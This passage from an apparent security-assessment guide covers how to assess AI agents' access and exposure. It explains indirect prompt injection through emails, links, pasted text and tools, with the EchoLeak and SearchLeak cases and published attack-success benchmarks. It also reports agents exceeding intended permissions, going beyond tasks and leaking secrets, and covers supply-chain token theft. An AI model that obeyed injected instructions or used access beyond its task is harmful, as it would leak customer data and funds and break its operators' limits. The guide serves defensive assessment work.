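| Owner | The named person who accepts the risk | Head of customer support |
| Purpose | The task, in one sentence | Answer billing complaints and refund duplicate charges |
| Model | Name, version and the company that runs it | Hosted model; the vendor chooses the version |
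| Tools | Every function and connector, including unused ones | Ticket search, account lookup, refunds, email |
| Identity | Account, type of credential, expiry date and anyone else who uses it | Own service account; token with no expiry date |
| Data read | Everything its permissions open | All customer accounts |
| Actions allowed | Everything it could change, send or delete | Refund any payment; email any address |
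| Outside content read | Text that people outside the organisation can write | Tickets and attachments |
| Last review | Date, reviewer and changes since then | Never reviewed |

The assessor should take the entries for data and actions from the settings of the systems involved. The agent's instructions may tell it to open only the account of the customer who wrote in, but the example token gives it access to every customer's account. If nobody can fill in a field, the assessor should write "unknown" and treat that as a finding.

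Huntress recommends similar fields but omits outside content, which is worth adding because it shows who could influence the agent without having an account. It also advises reviewing each agent at least quarterly, and whenever its owner, permissions, data or integrations change.

The identity field may be the hardest to fill in consistently, since products handle agent accounts differently and official work on the subject is unfinished. NIST's NCCoE is still seeking comments on its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, the assessor should at least record whether the client could cut off this agent without cutting off anything else.

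### Direct, inherited and combined access

Agents often have more access than anyone intended. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a study paid for by the security vendor Zenity, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Since a system normally blocks actions that its settings don't allow, many of these cases probably involved settings that were too broad. To find such settings, the assessor has to trace the access an agent gets from its own account, its surroundings and combinations of tools.

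**Direct access** is whatever the agent's own account and tokens permit. The assessor should list it system by system, separating the right to read from the right to change, send or delete. The list should include tools the task doesn't need, because the agent may use them anyway. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent a command shell for a task that required only reading and writing files. The agent went beyond the task in four of ten runs, but never did so after Goel removed the shell.

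**Inherited access**, which Goel calls ambient authority, comes from the environment in which the agent runs. An agent that runs commands on a cloud server can often use the credentials stored there, the server's network connections and the rights of the account that started it. The agent may have this access without anyone having intended it, and an attacker who can influence the agent can use the access without exploiting a software flaw.

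Goel tested this with an agent whose environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts, contained secrets such as keys. In all ten runs, the agent leaked secrets into its output, logs or network requests. When Goel removed the secrets from the environment, the agent leaked none and still completed every task. Goel used artificial tasks and a single model, GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old, so the leak rate is a poor guide to agents in ordinary use. An assessor can still use the result by listing everything in the agent's environment and checking which items its task requires.

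Agents can also inherit access from people. If an IT manager sets up an agent under her own account, the agent can do almost anything she can, and may still be able to long after she has forgotten about it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 professionals, 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

People can also gain access through an agent. Goel describes a company-wide assistant with broad credentials, which an employee could ask for source code that their own account can't open. To check for this, the assessor can compare the agent's access with that of its least privileged user. If the agent can open more, the assessor should test whether it would give that user the extra material.

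**Combined access** comes from using several tools or systems together. The support agent can look up any customer and email any address. Neither permission looks alarming on its own, but together they let the agent send any customer's details to a stranger. If a finance agent pays whatever the support agent marks as approved, the support agent can also trigger payments without a bank login.

Goel gives a less obvious example, a build pipeline, which is the automated system that tests and releases software. A coding agent may have no access to the client's live website but be allowed to start the pipeline. If the pipeline holds the website's credentials, the agent could reach the site by changing a script that the pipeline runs. In Goel's tests, pipeline scripts sent secrets out in all ten runs, but in none after a policy check was added.

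A diagram is probably the easiest way to trace such combinations. The assessor puts the agent's account in the middle and draws a line to every system it can use. The assessor then draws lines from each system to anything the agent can start there, and to any person or other agent that acts on what the agent writes there. A branch can end at a system that checks the rights of the person who made the original request. The finished diagram also shows what a thief could reach with the agent's token.

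### The procurement agent

In the joint guidance's procurement example, the attacker gets in through a low-risk tool. The agencies don't say what the tool does, so suppose it looks up delivery dates.

The agent's direct access lets it change contracts and approve payments. It needs some approval rights because the organisation wants it to manage procurement approvals by itself, but the right to change existing contracts is harder to justify. The organisation reviewed these permissions only when it first deployed the agent, so nobody later checked whether the agent still needed them.

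The delivery tool only needs to read dates, but an attacker who compromises it inherits all the procurement agent's privileges. Other agents also trust the procurement agent's output, so the attacker may be able to influence their actions too. The diagram would show an assessor the path from the tool to the company's money, even though the tool looks harmless by itself.

To find the permission that matters most, the assessor can remove each one in turn and ask what an attacker could still do. If an agent can both approve payments and change contracts, removing either permission leaves the attacker with the other. An attacker who can only change contracts might still alter the bank details that someone else later uses to pay a supplier.

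If the tool instead had its own credential that could read only delivery dates, the attacker could do neither of these things directly, though the tool could still feed the agent false data or hidden instructions. The takeover was possible because the tool could use the agent's full privileges, and the agent's rights over contracts and payments determined how much damage followed.

### The patching agent

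The patching agent described earlier deletes firewall logs for an insider who is outside the privileged IT group and presumably can't delete them directly. The agent can do this because it has write access to the logs. Installing a patch doesn't normally require changing old firewall logs, so this access goes beyond the agent's purpose.

The organisation also failed to check who was making the request. The agencies recommend checking a caller's identity against groups of users or agents. That check would have stopped this insider, but not a member of the IT group who wanted to hide something, or an agent that deleted logs after a legitimate but vague request to free up disk space. Without write access to the logs, the agent couldn't have deleted them in any of these cases.

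An agent's access to the logs may be difficult to remove in practice, because software that installs patches often runs with full administrator rights, which usually allow it to delete files on the same machine. Copying the logs straight to a separate system, where the agent's account can't change them, is more dependable. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

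Listing only "installs patches" under actions allowed in the agent's record would hide the problem. The accurate entry, "can change or delete files across company devices, including firewall logs", would give anyone asked to accept the risk as the agent's owner good reason to question the agent's access.

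## Assessing exposure to instructions hidden in content

Anyone who can write text that an AI agent reads may be able to influence what the agent does, which is why each agent's record needs a field for outside content. For an indirect prompt injection, an attacker only has to plant instructions in an email, web page or document and wait. An employee who asks the agent to summarise an inbox may see nothing odd, because the instructions can sit in text that doesn't show on the screen. The attacker doesn't even have to pick a target. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. (A system card is the document in which an AI company publishes its test results for a new model.)

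### Why a model can take content for instructions

The software around the model usually labels each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers train the model to put their own instructions above the user's, and to treat tool results as information. But the labels are part of the same input as the text they describe, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Unlike an operating system, which refuses a forbidden request every time, a model has only learned to favour some sources over others, and an attacker who finds the right wording can overcome that preference.

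A rule such as "never follow instructions found in content" would make most business agents useless, because much of what they read consists of requests they are supposed to act on. For example, a customer requests a refund in a ticket, and the support agent follows the refund policy it fetches from a document store. A hostile ticket may be as polite and plain as an honest one. They differ in whether the writer has the authority to make that particular request, and the text alone is often not enough to determine that.

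People also follow malicious instructions in messages they receive, which is why phishing works. But an employee who gets a strange request can phone a colleague. A single sentence might also fool a hundred copies of an agent running on the same model, whereas it wouldn't fool all of a hundred employees.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists many routes for hostile text: emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool replies, which an attacker may have tampered with. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email that persuades a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Unlike an ordinary phishing email, it only has to reach the inbox and does not need a person to open it.

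### Three conditions for serious harm

An injected instruction generally causes serious loss only when the agent takes in outside content, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, applies a narrower version to data theft, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way for the data to leave. Three of the design scales that Kim and colleagues use to describe agents measure much the same conditions: how far an agent relies on untrusted data, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and whether it can only reply, can also look things up, or can change things as well.

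The support agent described earlier meets all three conditions. If it could read only the public help pages, an attacker might get it to write a silly reply but would find nothing to steal. If it could only draft replies for an employee to send, the attacker would need the employee to miss the problem as well. This second restriction gives less protection than it appears to, because a busy employee may act on a false summary without opening the ticket.

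Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. Email is the obvious one, but an agent that can display a link may also be able to leak data. If the link's address contains a customer's details, opening it sends those details to whoever runs the website. Web searches, calendar invitations and shared documents can also carry data out of the company.

The three conditions may also be spread over several agents. Suppose one agent summarizes tickets, and another reads the summaries and approves payments. Assessed separately, neither meets all three conditions, since the first can't pay anyone and the second never reads outside text directly, but together they do. Memory can have the same effect over time, if an agent saves text from a hostile document on Monday and uses it on Thursday while handling payroll. The access diagram from the previous stage of the assessment should therefore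 also show where outside text goes after the first agent has read it.

### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract data by sending a single crafted email, without anyone at the target company clicking on anything. The attack got past both a Microsoft classifier meant to catch such emails and a step that removed links from the assistant's output.

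The data at risk included chat histories, documents and material on the file-sharing service SharePoint, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

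The client couldn't inspect or repair the classifier, and for about four months it had no way to know the flaw existed. But it could have limited which files the assistant could search, which would have reduced the loss whatever method the attacker used.

The second case, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. The Next Web reports that researchers at the security company Varonis combined three bugs in Copilot's Enterprise Search feature so that one click on a crafted link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The link pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that an attacker could also have taken login codes. Microsoft has mitigated the flaw. It rated SearchLeak critical but gave it a score of only 6.5, while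 the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A provider that sorts flaws purely by score might have given this one low priority.

SearchLeak is a borderline example of indirect injection, because the instruction came in a link the employee clicked rather than in a document the assistant fetched. It still belongs in an assessment because the result for the client would have been the same, and a filter that checks only retrieved documents wouldn't have examined the link.

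Both cases are researchers' demonstrations. They prove that the attacks worked on a widely used product with its defences running, which a laboratory test can't do, but they don't show how often criminals try such attacks or succeed. Kim and colleagues mention incidents that sound worse, including attackers who exploited web agents to get into people's bank accounts and injection attacks that reached private code repositories. Their summary lists no victims or losses and doesn't separate demonstrations from crimes, so a provider should read the original report of any such incident before telling a client that it had a real victim.

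Real thefts may also go unnoticed because a hijacked agent's log entries can look legitimate, so a lack of known victims is at most weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Measured success rates

Most published figures on this exposure come from AI developers and from Gray Swan, a company that organises contests to attack AI systems. Gray Swan's main benchmark grew out of a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In these contests, people try to write hidden instructions that make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. For the benchmark, Gray Swan keeps the attacks that work on several models. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 had 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios.

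On this benchmark, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models with their standard blocking classifiers but without injection-specific protections, and tested the other companies' models as offered to the public, with whatever safeguards those services include.

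Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the model a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts. By September its rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against known tricks, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give false confidence. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, to test coding and agents that operate a computer's screen. The browser test used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. Each cell gives the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

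| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Anthropic argues that the coding figures overstate the danger. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and a real attacker seldom knows a client's set-up or gets 200 attempts without anyone noticing. This argument is fair for an agent that the client built for itself, but weaker for a product that thousands of companies use, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private.

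Most of the successful coding attacks were on requests handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Requests go to Opus 4.8 when one of Anthropic's classifiers detects certain cybersecurity content. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including every one on which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifier is meant to stop people misusing the model for hacking, but here it made the agent easier to hijack. A client whose agent works on security-related code may be paying for Fable 5.1 but getting Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to injection on many requests.

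OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own automated test, up from 96.23%. The remaining 0.21% succeeded. TechRepublic reports that attacks in this kind of test succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, all earlier OpenAI models. It notes that these rates are not the probability of a real breach.

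Luna was the safest of the three by those figures, but the order was reversed in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July. There, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. A provider can't tell a client which model is safest based on one developer's test.

All these figures are for models released by September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a newer Anthropic system card that also has a section on prompt injection, so an assessor should look up the card for the version the client runs.

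### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 1% and n = 100, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, that chance would be about 19% over 100 attempts and about 88% over 1,000.

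Here n is the number of hostile attempts, so the 500 honest emails an agent might read in a day don't add to it. But a stranger can send the support desk a hundred tickets in an afternoon with almost no effort, and the one that works may do its damage in seconds.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, and published results show how far off the formula can be. The table below applies the formula to four tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, come from VentureBeat.

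| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 200 | almost 100% | 78% |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success each time, mainly because an average rate hides large differences between situations. Suppose one agent in ten follows a tenth of the hidden instructions it reads and the other nine never follow any. The average success rate is 1%. After a hundred attempts on each agent, the attacker will almost certainly have hijacked the weak one and none of the others, so the chance that an agent picked at random has been hijacked is about 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts. The client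 needs to know whether its own agent is the weak one, which it cannot learn from a published average.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that raise the client's risk. Attackers learn from failure, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. The attacker's skill can make a large difference. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version in 90.93%.

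Once an attacker finds wording that works on one company's agent, the same wording will probably work on others that use the same product with similar settings. A provider that runs one agent for forty clients should therefore treat the risks to those clients as linked, since it may see no successful attacks for a year and then forty in one morning.

When a filter blocks an injected instruction, staff who are monitoring it learn that someone is attempting an attack and can stop the agent from reading that sender's messages. Limiting how many messages the agent processes from one sender also reduces n, although attackers can open new addresses. It seems wise to use the formula only to check reassuring percentages, not to turn a vendor's rate into a yearly probability of a breach.

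### Training the model

Developers can train a model to resist injection. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate malicious instructions, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is an 18-fold improvement on OpenAI's test. But GPT-Red also generates the test attacks, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. The results for Opus 5 against the two versions of Shade suggest that a new attacker could succeed more often.

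Training can also strengthen a model against one route and leave it weaker against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (late September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but also discloses a type of malicious instruction that it follows more readily than earlier models did. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that staff paste in themselves. Few clients would think to list pasted text as outside content, but an accountant might, for example, copy a supplier's email into the chat and ask for a reply, and the model would then receive a stranger's words as part of the accountant's message.

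If the vendor chooses the model version, as with the support agent, the client could acquire a weakness like this overnight without changing any setting.

### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter inspects content before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, check tool call results for anything that looks like an injected instruction. In coding, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. If a single success is enough to steal the customer database, the number of scenarios with at least one success matters more than the overall success rate.

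Filters did less for Opus 4.6. When an attacker had 200 attempts against an agent operating a screen, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the chance of success only from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft's filter missed the crafted email. The six agencies recommend injection filters but expect strong input controls to only "partially mitigate" common risks.

A second filter can check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes, which check incoming text, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Together they stopped every attack in the browser test. The combination is stronger than either check alone if the two fail for different reasons, as Anthropic designed them to.

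Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products, but an agent that a client builds directly on the model may not have these protections by default. The assessor should ask to see the setting.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

A third approach is to limit what a hidden instruction can achieve, since the model may follow it. The agencies suggest giving agents separate roles, such as a "reader" and an "actuator", with clear boundaries between them. At the support desk, the reader would read the ticket but have no tools. It would fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the customer number, the date of the charge and the amount. Ordinary software would then check that the account shows two equal charges before the actuator issued a refund.

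An attacker who controls the reader can still put a false amount in the form, but can't make the actuator send an email or open another account, because the form has no field for either action. The fixed fields are essential because a free-text summary from the reader could carry the hidden instruction to the actuator, which might follow it.

Microsoft has worked on a more general version, with techniques that include "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and FIDES, which uses information-flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting depends on the model to respect the marks, whereas information-flow control enforces a fixed rule in software. The software labels each piece of data by its source, and anything the model produces after reading untrusted data carries the same label. Before a sensitive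 tool runs, the rule checks the label and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced it. The rule doesn't interpret the text, so clever wording can't change the outcome.

PYMNTS describes FIDES as preventing indirect injection deterministically, which is a stronger claim than a low attack success rate. The guarantee depends on people setting the labels and rules correctly. Failing to mark a supplier's invoice as untrusted, or a change of bank details as sensitive, would leave a gap. False data, such as a forged invoice, also remains a problem.

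Separation also makes the agent less useful to the client. A support agent has to act on what strangers write, and a strict rule would send every refund to an employee. Clients will be tempted to make exceptions, and the assessor should review those as carefully as the rule itself.

### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Dehghantanha concludes that whoever runs an agent must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and that no single safeguard is reliable in the worst case. On this view, the client can only contain the flaw.

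The Decoder article also reports the best evidence on the other side. In July, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts had succeeded, and the figure for the previous model, Opus 4.8, was 31.5%. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who wrote that with layered defences the success rate "drops to ~0". If that's right, whether a perfect fix exists may not matter much in practice, since companies rely on many imperfect security measures.

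The browser result is impressive, but it covers one kind of agent inside Anthropic's own product, with ten attempts per scenario. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, finding no successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. In coding, the stronger attacker succeeded in 18.21% of attempts against the same model with probes on, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The results don't contradict each other, because the coding test didn't include the second half of auto mode, which might have stopped many of those attacks. But they show that "about zero" holds for a particular product, setting and attacker.

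Planning for containment is safer than relying on the model. A client that limits its agents' access will lose some convenience if Cherny turns out to be right about agents in general, but a client that relies on the model could lose its customer database if Dehghantanha is right. Better models and filters still reduce how often something goes wrong, and a client with a choice should take the more resistant product. But they aren't a good reason to give an agent access that would otherwise be unsafe.

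### Questions to ask about each agent

The assessor should be able to answer some of these questions from the agent's record and access diagram. The others will require the settings, the vendor's documents or a short test.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who outside the organisation can put text in front of the agent? | Mail, attachments, web pages, shared files, links that start a request, and text that staff paste in |
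| Does the agent read that text without anyone asking it to? | Automatic triggers, and any limit on messages from one sender |
| What could it open or change while it has the text in front of it? | Everything the agent's credentials permit, whatever its instructions say |
| How could data leave? | Email, links, web requests, shared documents and calendar invitations |
| Where does the text go next? | Memory, summaries and other agents that rely on them |
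| Which model handles the request? | The version in use and any older model that takes over some requests |
| Which safeguards are on? | The actual setting, and whether published test results used the same one |
| What stands between reading and acting? | A fixed check outside the model, or only the model's own judgment |
| Who would notice an attempt? | Alerts from filters, and a person who receives them |

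If the vendor of a bought-in product declines to answer any of these questions, the assessor should rate the agent as if the relevant safeguard were missing.

The questions about access and routes out usually lead to the cheapest improvements. The support agent needs to send email, but its mail tool could refuse any address other than the one on the customer's account. The refund service could pay only to the card that made the original payment. These limits would stop a stranger from collecting money or data directly, but not a dishonest customer from getting another customer's invoice sent to her own registered address. Preventing that would also require the narrower token described earlier, with ordinary software choosing which account it opens before the model reads the ticket.

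## Assessing exposure through third-party components and stolen access

An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools or holds its credentials doesn't have to deceive the model. Better-trained models and injection filters do little against this attacker, because the hostile request may never reach the model. The assessor has to look at the suppliers, accounts and computers around the agent instead.

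### Ways in that bypass the model

Attackers can gain access through a tampered tool or connector. They may publish a malicious one under a trustworthy name, or add harmful code to an update of one that used to be safe. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. It had worked normally for 15 versions, and then a new release began secretly copying every outgoing email to its developer. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. The leak did not come from an error by the models using the package, which sent the emails as instructed.

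An attacker can also steal an access token and send requests directly to the mail service or database. These requests bypass the agent's instructions and any approval step in the software around the model, so the only remaining limits are those the service or database itself enforces.

Sometimes the platform that runs the agents has a flaw in how it checks identity. In January 2026, AppOmni, another security company, disclosed such a flaw in ServiceNow, which many large companies use to handle IT requests. The platform accepted a secret that was the same for every customer and trusted an email address as proof of who was asking. An outsider who knew an administrator's address could therefore give orders to the company's AI agents as that administrator, without a password or a second login step. AppOmni's researcher got an agent to create a new account with full administrator rights. ServiceNow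 had fixed the flaw in October 2025 on most of the systems it hosts, and said it knew of no attacks using it.

The last way in is through a computer where an agent is already trusted. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop often works with the engineer's saved logins. Malware running under the same account can usually copy those logins, or give the agent instructions that appear to come from the engineer.

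### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held access tokens for their systems.

Mandiant, the Google security subsidiary Salesloft hired to investigate, found that an attacker had accessed Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between March and June 2025. The attacker later reached Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attacker used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the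 tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce.

Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August, after finding that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Google said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Several security companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, confirmed that some of their data had been stolen. Cloudflare, which gave an unusually detailed account, said the attacker copied the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

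A client that had thoroughly tested Drift's chat agent for prompt injection and found nothing would have been just as exposed, because the attackers never had to manipulate its model.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Users share add-ons for it, called skills, on a public site called ClawHub. A skill consists of instructions and sometimes code. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked on the site, about 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign.

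The skills in that campaign were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and came with instructions for the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. So the trick mainly targeted the user, who had less reason than usual to be suspicious because many genuine add-ons also need other software.

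Koi counted malicious skills but did not measure how many people they harmed, and each skill may have had thousands of users or none. A less important limitation is that Koi sells products for vetting this kind of software. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills and hiding those that several people had reported. This helps only after someone has noticed the problem, possibly because their passwords were stolen.

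An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop brings this exposure into the client's systems, whether or not the client has approved it. If the assessor finds a known malicious skill on the laptop, removing it isn't enough, because the attacker may already have every credential stored there.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what could be the largest financial theft ever. Binance published a report on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length.

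The attack began in June. An engineer on Binance's wallet team, whom the report calls Engineer A, clicked on a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had already learned Engineer A's role and who else was on the team.

In September they approached Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. A supposed project director made contact through a genuine recruitment site, and a supposed HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) also reports a video call with the chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Near the end of one interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment and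 did so on a work computer. Setting it up ran malware, which replaced part of a genuine development tool and connected to the attackers' server. The computer's security software didn't detect it.

On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.

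Nine days later, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with the credentials stolen from Engineer A, and ran a script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Other wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, two more cryptocurrencies.

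*The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (Security Buzz, 2026) puts the theft at $6.36 billion and says most of the money moved within about 20 minutes. But the attackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, according to *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this didn't stop them all. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

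Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. A private key is the secret that authorises payments from a wallet. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because the signing service accepted requests from a container they had deployed with a real engineer's token. If so, the signing service was a confused deputy, and no AI was involved in that step.

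The same update mentioned only one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the account included three engineers' computers and an AI tool. A provider advising a client in the first hours of an incident should expect similar revisions.

### What is not public about the AI tool

Binance hasn't explained publicly what the tool was for, which model it used or whether it could act on its own. It may not have been an agent. It's also unclear how the tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others. There are at least three possibilities, and each would call for a different safeguard.

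- The tool could already run commands or distribute software on other engineers' computers, and the attackers used it through Engineer B's normal login. The remedy would be narrower access, and a check on whether Engineer B should be able to do this.
- The attackers broke into the tool itself and used its credentials. The client would then need to protect the tool's server and tokens as carefully as an administrator's account.
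- The attackers planted something in the tool, such as a file or an instruction, that affected the other two engineers when they used it. This could be a form of prompt injection.

The published accounts leave it unclear whether the attackers broke into the AI tool or used an ordinary login. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which suggests a break-in. But Muncaster says the attackers accessed the tool via Engineer B's computer, which would also fit an ordinary login. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls. That may mean the controls were too loose, though a careful company would probably rebuild them after any attack like this.

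News coverage can make the tool's role look larger than it was. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets, but in her timeline they used it nine days earlier, to reach the two engineers' systems. In the published account, the theft relied on a stolen token and a script, so a provider shouldn't tell a client that an AI agent gave away $6.3 billion.

### Whether the AI tool was the only new element

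Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new thing in the attack. He says the rest was classical and that "none of it required a model," listing a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

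This seems right for the steps that Binance has described. Security experts had been warning about fake job interviews by North Korean hackers for years, and engineers lost deployment tokens to malware long before they had AI assistants. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal stands to gain from the attention to fake interviews. But his point about the AI tool doesn't obviously help to sell that system.

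Binance also mentions an "advanced transaction-authorisation method" and previously unknown malware, but it hasn't published enough about either for an outsider to judge how new they were. Even if the attack didn't require AI, the attackers could have used it to write the malware or play the recruiter, and nobody outside the investigation would be able to tell.

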